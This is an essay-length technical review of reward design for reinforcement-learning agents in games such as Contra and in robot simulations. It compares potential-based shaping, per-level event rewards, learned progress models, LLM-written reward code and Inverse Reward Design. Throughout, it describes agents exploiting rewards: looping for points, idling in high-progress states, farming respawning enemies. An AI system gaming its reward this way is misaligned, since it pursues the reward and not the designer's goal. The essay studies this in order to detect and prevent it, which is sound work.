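The bonus can also be too easy to get. The code might award it when the health of the level 1 boss's main core falls to zero, but on level 2 other enemies can use the memory slot that stored that health. Killing whichever enemy occupies the slot would then count as a win and end the episode. The optimal policy would be to kill that enemy as soon as possible, and a well-chosen potential might help the agent learn that policy faster.

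### The case for ad hoc shaping

Designers who prefer ad hoc terms can argue that the guarantee covers too little to justify its restrictions. They can also argue that ad hoc shaping often trains agents faster in practice, and that a designer can watch the agent and change the reward if it starts to exploit a term.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) argues for potential-based methods but acknowledges that ordinary shaping has worked well, including in the complex team game Dota 2. Jeon and colleagues likewise note that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on direct shaping. They also had to depart from the exact formula to get good training results with their own potential-based terms.

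These successes show that ad hoc shaping can work, but not that it is faster than a potential-based version of the same terms. In the humanoid benchmark, which compared the two, direct shaping was no faster. What is rewarded may matter more than the form of the reward. For example, a direct reward for hitting the core on level 2 of Contra at least encourages the agent to attack the obstacle, unlike a potential based on the scroll position.

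Watching the agent works best when the abuse is obvious, like a boat driving in circles, but smaller effects are easy to miss. In the humanoid benchmark, the robot with direct shaping ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, close to the target of 0.6. With the potential-based version of the same term, it ran at 0.639 metres and had a slightly higher baseline return. The direct term seems to have made the robot run about four centimetres lower, but someone watching would probably have seen nothing wrong.

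The designer also has to watch again on every new level, because a term that was safe on the last level may not be safe on the new one. Software could do some of this work. Bahrpeyma proposes automated checks for potential-based structure, correct final states and profitable cycles, but describes them as a promising research problem.

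## Repairs and what each one costs

When a reward stops tracking progress, a developer can rewrite it for the new level, limit how much reward it can give, learn a replacement from recordings, or treat it as unreliable outside the levels it was written for. All of these require some knowledge of the new level, and getting that knowledge takes most of the effort.

### A separate reward for each layout

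After the failure on level 2 of Contra, kaihe replaced the single reward formula with a set of events, described in *9. Fixed Anchor for Save and Load*. Each event has a weight and a trigger, which is a function that compares two consecutive snapshots of the console's memory and returns a number. The number is zero if the event didn't happen. Each event adds its number times its weight to the reward.

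The trigger for hitting an enemy compares the 16 health bytes before and after a step and adds up the decreases, skipping empty slots and the respawning rocks of level 3. Suppose in one step a turret's health drops from 8 to 7, a soldier with 1 health appears in an empty slot that held 240, and a respawning rock drops from 1 to 0. The trigger returns 1, whereas adding up every decrease would return 241.

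A table called `EVENTS_BY_LEVEL` then selects the events for each level. These are the ones that depend on the layout:

| Event | Reward | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Screen scrolls forward | 1/30 per pixel | Jungle and snow levels, not the indoor bases |
| Screen scrolls up | 0.5 per pixel | The waterfall on level 3 |
| Core destroyed | 10 | The indoor bases |

This fixes the original mistake directly, because the reward no longer treats the room index on level 2 as distance. Someone had to work out what counts as progress on each layout and which bytes record it. kaihe, who can't read the assembly code in the Contra disassembly, left most of that to language models and credits Claude with matching the addresses to the game's logic. This takes much less work than searching memory by hand, but kaihe can't check a trigger by reading the code behind it.

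As a check, kaihe instead offers a printed list of events from a winning run on level 2. The list includes weapon pickups, weapon upgrades and the end of the level, but no destroyed cores, although the player has to destroy one in every room. It probably omits some events, since it includes no hits on enemies either. Even so, it doesn't confirm the one trigger written for this kind of level.

A table indexed by level also works only if the direction of progress stays the same throughout each level. That is true for most of Contra, but in Labyrinth Zone the player has to run left for half a minute, and the designer would need a separate entry for that stretch.

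### Random search beats the game with these events

In *10. Search to Win the Game*, kaihe reports that a random search scored by these events beat all eight levels, each in about a minute on a 32-core laptop. From a saved state, the program tries 512 random continuations of 48 actions (about 2.4 seconds of play). It keeps a random portion of the best one, at least half, and repeats from there. If the best continuation ends in death, or if the total reward hasn't improved for eight rounds, the program goes back up to 30 actions and tries again.

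A month earlier, the search in *3. Action Test* had got stuck at the first boss because single hits earned no reward. The events fixed that, but the new search also looks more than twice as far ahead and tries twice as many continuations. It draws its actions from a table, fitted separately to each level, of how often human players followed one action with another. The table favours pressing up on level 2 and jumping on level 3, so the actions as well as the reward depend on knowledge of the layout. kaihe writes that the search also works without the table, only more slowly, but gives no times.

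The result is still good evidence that the reward is informative. It ranked 2.4-second continuations well enough for the program to finish every level. Running right at full speed for that long scrolls the screen about 144 pixels and earns a reward of 4.8, about as much as five hits on enemies, so the reward favored continuing to move right.

The search's success doesn't show that an agent can learn from the reward. Unlike a trained player, the search program can undo a fatal mistake. It produces a fixed list of button presses for one starting state, whereas a policy has to choose actions based on the current screen without first trying 512 futures. On level 2, PPO failed to learn even though kaihe had already given it a reward for each hit on a core. The search also doesn't have to estimate the long-run value of a habit, so it can succeed with a reward that a learner would eventually exploit,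 such as the points for swapping weapons back and forth.

### Paying for each milestone once

If a designer can't rule out a loop that earns reward, it helps to limit how much the agent can earn from it. The running maximum does this for position. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) does it for events in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent receives an instruction such as "put the red ball next to the blue box" and is rewarded only for completing it. *ELLA* adds a bonus for finishing a smaller task on the way, such as going to the red ball, but the agent can earn it only once per small task in an episode.

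One classifier, trained in advance on examples, recognises when a small task is finished. A second learns during training which small tasks matter for each instruction. At first it treats them all as relevant. Each time the agent succeeds at the same instruction again, the program keeps only the small tasks common to all the successful runs, so it discards a detour to a green key after a successful run that didn't include it.

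When the agent completes the instruction, the last reward takes all the bonuses back, adjusted for discounting. With γ at 0.99, a bonus of 1 at step 10 becomes a deduction of 1.22 at step 30. A successful run therefore has the same return as it would without shaping. Failed runs keep their bonuses, because an agent that has never succeeded needs them most. To stop a failed run from earning more than a successful one, Mirchandani and colleagues keep the bonus below

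γᴴ × r / n

where H is the time limit, r is the reward for succeeding at the last moment and n is the number of small tasks.

This limit allows large bonuses in a short task but almost none in a long one. Suppose a win on level 2 of Contra is worth 100 and there are five cores to destroy. Without discounting, the bonus for each core can be up to 20. With γ at 0.99 and a win after 1,000 steps, the limit is 0.0009, and with the 4,000-step time limit from kaihe's first reward, it is below 10⁻¹⁶. Mirchandani and colleagues suggest using an estimate of how long a good run takes instead of the full time limit. The formula is also stricter than necessary, since it ignores the discounting of the bonuses. But a developer with a long level would probably still have to raise the discount factor or give up the guarantee.

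Mirchandani and colleagues compared the method with plain PPO on six kinds of task, with three runs each. It learned faster on most of them. The benefit was clearest in a task with a locked door, where a bonus for picking up keys helped the agent complete a step that random exploration rarely completes. The gain was marginal on the most varied task, which has over 1.5 million possible instructions, and there was no gain where the task consisted mostly of going to the right object.

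BabyAI places its objects at random, so these milestones had to work in new layouts. They did, because going to a ball means the same thing wherever the ball is. However, each small task needed 15,000 positive and negative pairs of training examples. In an emulator, a byte such as Contra's count of remaining cores could replace the first classifier without any training examples. The method would still assume that the milestone exists on the new level. The waterfall level has no cores, so a bonus for destroying them would neither guide nor mislead the agent there.

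### Imitation first, then the game's score

*7. Behavior Cloning* proposes to avoid most of the reward design. In the first phase, a neural network learns to predict a human player's button presses from the screen and a short text describing the goal. This needs no reward, so a misleading memory variable can't affect it. In the second phase, reinforcement learning improves the network using only the game's score. The agent should begin this phase able to reach a core and shoot it, which PPO on level 2 never learned to do reliably.

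The work then moves from writing rewards to recording play. The first recording program sampled the controller 20 times a second and marked a button as held for the whole interval if the player had pressed it at any point. *8. Behavior Data Collection* (2026) reports that none of the winning runs in the dataset still won when replayed from this record, because quick taps had become long presses. kaihe solved this by slowing the game to 20 steps a second, the fastest rate at which the planned network could respond.

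The player recorded runs without a death by saving the game at good moments and returning to the last save after every mistake. This makes clean runs practical to record, but they contain few examples of getting out of trouble, which an imitator will need when it drifts off the recorded path.

The log contains no results from the imitation training. Its tenth chapter, dated 31 March 2026, includes winning runs for all eight levels, found by the random search, and still lists the imitation training as the next step.

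The proposal also doesn't discuss a problem with its second phase. kaihe writes that this phase needs no hand-made shaping because a higher score means a better run. On level 1, though, soldiers keep arriving for as long as the player stands still, so an agent could collect points by killing them without advancing, much as the CoastRunners agent collected points by hitting targets without finishing the race. A policy that already plays well may never try this, but imitation doesn't change which policy earns the highest score. The plan therefore depends on having recordings for every layout and a score that goes up mainly when the player advances.

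### Learning progress from recordings

Recordings can also supply the reward itself. An early example for the same console is Tom Murphy's program learnfun, which kaihe mentions in *2. Enhance Boss Fight Training*. It looks for memory addresses whose values correlate with winning. Recent methods use video instead of memory and assume that later frames in a recording of someone succeeding show more progress. *Large Reward Models* (2026) takes eleven evenly spaced frames from each robot video and labels them from 0 to 1. *ProgAgent* (2026) trains a network to estimate how far a frame lies between a starting frame and the goal, and uses the estimate as a potential function.

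This handles detours that scroll position gets wrong. In a video of someone finishing Labyrinth Zone, the run to the left comes after the turning point, so it counts as progress, but so does any time the player spends waiting or wandering. *Grana* (2026), another method for robots, tries to correct for such setbacks using marked boundaries between subtasks and judgements of how good each action was. After a failure, its progress curve falls back to the start of the current subtask but keeps the credit for finished subtasks.

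In *Rank-Then-Act*, Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a learned measure still works when the level changes, using Catrap, a puzzle game for the Game Boy. They trained a model, which takes both images and text as input, to put shuffled frames from expert play back in order, with the first frame kept in place as a reference. They scored its ordering with Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means the right order, −1 means exactly reversed, and 0 means no relationship. The table shows a selection of their results.

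| Model trained on | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from these videos | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| The same level | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Level 1 | 0.90 | −0.12 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Level 2 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Level 4 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| All levels | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 70 Game Boy playthroughs | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

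Almost any training carries over to level 1, which Maksyuta and colleagues attribute to level 1 being simpler. Training on level 1 can fail completely on other levels. The model trained on level 1 has a very slight tendency to put an expert's frames from level 3 in reverse order, so an agent that copied the expert there would receive a slightly negative reward. A developer who had tested this model only on levels 2 and 4, where it scores 0.60 and 0.64, would not have seen the problem. More varied training helps on level 3 but hardly at all on level 8.

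During reinforcement learning, the model orders the last 15 frames every 15 steps, and the agent's only reward is the correlation between that order and the actual one. Maksyuta and colleagues report that this reward led to higher success rates on three Catrap levels and a Kirby game than the other video-based rewards they tried. Two of the Catrap levels require backtracking out of dead ends, which a reward based on position would penalize.

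However, the reward does not take earlier frames into account. In World 4-4 of Super Mario Bros., each lap of the looping corridor looks like steady forward movement except when the game sends Mario back. Nearly every set of 15 frames would earn close to the full reward on every lap, and finishing the castle would end the rewards. Nobody has tested this, but limiting each reward clearly doesn't limit the total an agent can collect.

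### Having a language model write the reward

Eureka (2023) made it common to let a language model write reward code. According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, the model receives the environment's source code and a task description, then writes several reward functions. The system trains agents on them, summarises the training statistics in text, and has the model revise the best candidates. The resulting rewards beat rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

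Most of the compute goes to training. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) points out that methods of this kind need many full training runs, because agents have to learn before each round of revision. kaihe's first Contra agent took 32 million decisions to train, so trying ten candidate rewards at that length would take 320 million decisions for one level.

The model also has to know what the variables mean. *MLREF* (2026), a later system, prompts the model to build the reward from useful variables in the environment. Variables in a robot simulator have clear names and fixed meanings, but a console has 2,048 numbered bytes. Even a helpful name such as `xscroll` could lead a language model to make the same mistake on level 2 that kaihe made. The Contra disassembly solved this problem for the event system, but most games don't have a disassembly.

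In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) combine this approach with potential-based shaping. The language model GPT-4o divides a robot task into steps, such as moving to an object and grasping it. It then writes code that recognises the current step from the state and returns a number for overall progress. That number serves as the potential, and the agent also gets a bonus for success.

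On some long tasks with simulated robot arms, this method succeeded nearly every time, while the methods it was compared with succeeded less than 15% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding the agent with the progress number itself on every step, instead of the change in potential. The success rate rose at first and then fell, while the total reward kept rising. The agent had found states with high progress that didn't lead to success, and it collected reward by staying in them, just as an agent rewarded for its position on every step can collect reward by standing still near the exit. The progress function didn't cause this problem when it was used as a potential.

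Zhang and colleagues' shaping term, as written, doesn't set the potential to zero when an episode ends, although the guarantee requires it.

They also tested trained agents on new tasks. For example, an agent that had learned to open a tap had to close a drawer or press a button. Every method did worse on the new tasks, but performance dropped least with theirs, mainly because the agent also receives a short description of the current step. This tests the policy, not how well a progress function written for one layout would work on another. That function recognises each step from particular features of the state, so the language model would have to write a new one for a level that works differently.

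### What trial and error does to a reward

People and language models usually revise a reward by trying it, watching the agent and adjusting. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this method by asking 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, to design a reward for a small grid world. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. The goal is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry.

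Each participant had an hour to choose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well as the best policy for the real goal. 83% of the rewards passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners.

Whether one participant's reward worked depended on the layout. It gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it was only one of the two, and 1 when it was neither. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, so it keeps collecting 0.5. On the smaller of the study's two grids, the food is 3 steps from the water in the easiest layout and 9 in the hardest. An agent that leaves the water with its thirst quenched has a 73% chance of still being able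 to eat when it arrives after 3 steps, but only a 39% chance after 9. The trip is therefore worth making in the easiest layout, but in the hardest the best policy is to stay at the water and never eat.

Most participants (83%) arrived at such numbers by asking how good each state is, while only 30% mentioned that the agent adds up rewards over time. Almost all participants used shaping, although every available algorithm could learn the task without it.

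Booth and colleagues also found that rewards become fitted to the learning algorithm used to test them. They looked at 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout. Fifteen of them had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well they worked with a discount factor of 0.99, then changed only that factor to 0.8 and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost unrelated. A designer who tunes a reward on level 1 may therefore be fitting it to the training settings as much as to the level, and both may change later, as they did in kaihe's project.

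This was one small task in a one-hour session, and the researchers shrank the grid partway through because people were struggling. A professional with weeks to work on it would presumably do better. But the participants knew in advance that food and water would move, and someone tuning a reward on the first level of a game usually doesn't take such changes into account.

### Treating the reward as evidence

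If designers can't be expected to get the reward right for levels they haven't considered, an agent could treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants instead of taking it literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) take this approach in *Inverse Reward Design*. They assume the designer chose the reward because it leads to good behaviour in the training environment, and they infer nothing from it about situations that didn't occur there.

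In their model, the true reward is a sum of features, such as the number of grass squares crossed, each multiplied by an unknown weight. The probability that a designer with true weights w would write the reward they wrote is proportional to

exp(β w · φ)

Here φ is the average count of each feature when an agent follows the written reward in the training environment, and β is the designer's assumed skill at writing rewards.

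Suppose the agent's route in training reaches the target once, crosses two grass squares and never meets lava. If the true weights are 10 for the target, −1 for grass and 0 for lava, the route earns a reward of 8, and it would still earn 8 if the weight for lava were −50. The written reward fits both possibilities equally well, so the agent can't tell whether lava is harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the agent plan for the worst of a sample of plausible rewards, which leads it to go around lava.

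The experiments used random maps to compare a cautious agent with one that took the written reward literally. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The literal agent often walked through the lava when that route was shorter, while the cautious agent largely avoided it. The cautious agent also did better when two sensors that had always agreed in training gave different readings on the test map. It went to the target on which both sensors agreed, while the literal agent could be misled by a single sensor.

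The results were much worse when the designer had first trained a classifier to label every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no label for lava, so it sometimes labeled lava as "target". A reward based on scroll position has the same problem on level 2 of Contra. The software converts a new room into 256 pixels of distance before the agent reasons about the reward, so nothing looks unfamiliar. The agent would need a feature that separates the levels, such as the byte that records whether a level is indoors. That byte is always 0 on level 1, so its weight would be unknown, and the agent would treat its reward as unreliable indoors.

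An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar might refuse to enter the second room. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their agent would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and they suggest having it ask the designer instead. Their method also has to solve a planning problem many times, which is feasible on a small grid but not in a console game. It works only if the true reward is roughly a weighted sum of the available features.

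*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) turns the same idea into a method for writing rewards. The designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, without trying to make it work elsewhere, and the method infers a single reward consistent with all of them. In the experiments, this took designers less effort than writing a single reward for all the environments, and the agents performed better. kaihe's table of events by level also starts with separate rewards, but it doesn't combine them, so it doesn't cover levels that aren't in the table.

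### Checks before training on a new level

The easiest check is to run the reward code over a recorded win and some failed runs. The trouble with kaihe's first recordings is another reason to save the memory values as well as the button presses.

The next step is to search for loops that let an agent keep collecting reward without making progress. A designer can add up the reward around a suspicious loop by hand, but only for loops they think of. A random search like kaihe's can look for others. The developer removes the rewards for finishing the level and lets the search collect as much of the remaining reward as it can. If it can keep collecting reward without getting closer to the exit, a learning agent may learn to do the same, though finding no loop doesn't prove that none exists. With continuations of 2.4 seconds, the search would find a respawning enemy but not a long lap through one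 of Mario's castles, so some attempts should run much longer.

The same short runs also test the controls. kaihe recommends this because a few minutes of testing would have revealed the stuck fire button that wasted a whole training run.

Once training begins, the program should log every reward term separately. In the test episodes of kaihe's baseline, the penalty for the last death was probably missing, and the total rewards alone would not have shown this.

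The same chart should also show the share of episodes that finish the level. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the reward rose while the success rate fell, which showed that the agent was learning the wrong thing. This sign is less clear early in training, because an agent that is still learning the way to the boss will also earn more without winning. The recorded win helps because it shows roughly how much distance, score and damage a successful run collects. If an agent earns far more than that from any one term and still doesn't finish, the developer should stop training and watch the agent play.
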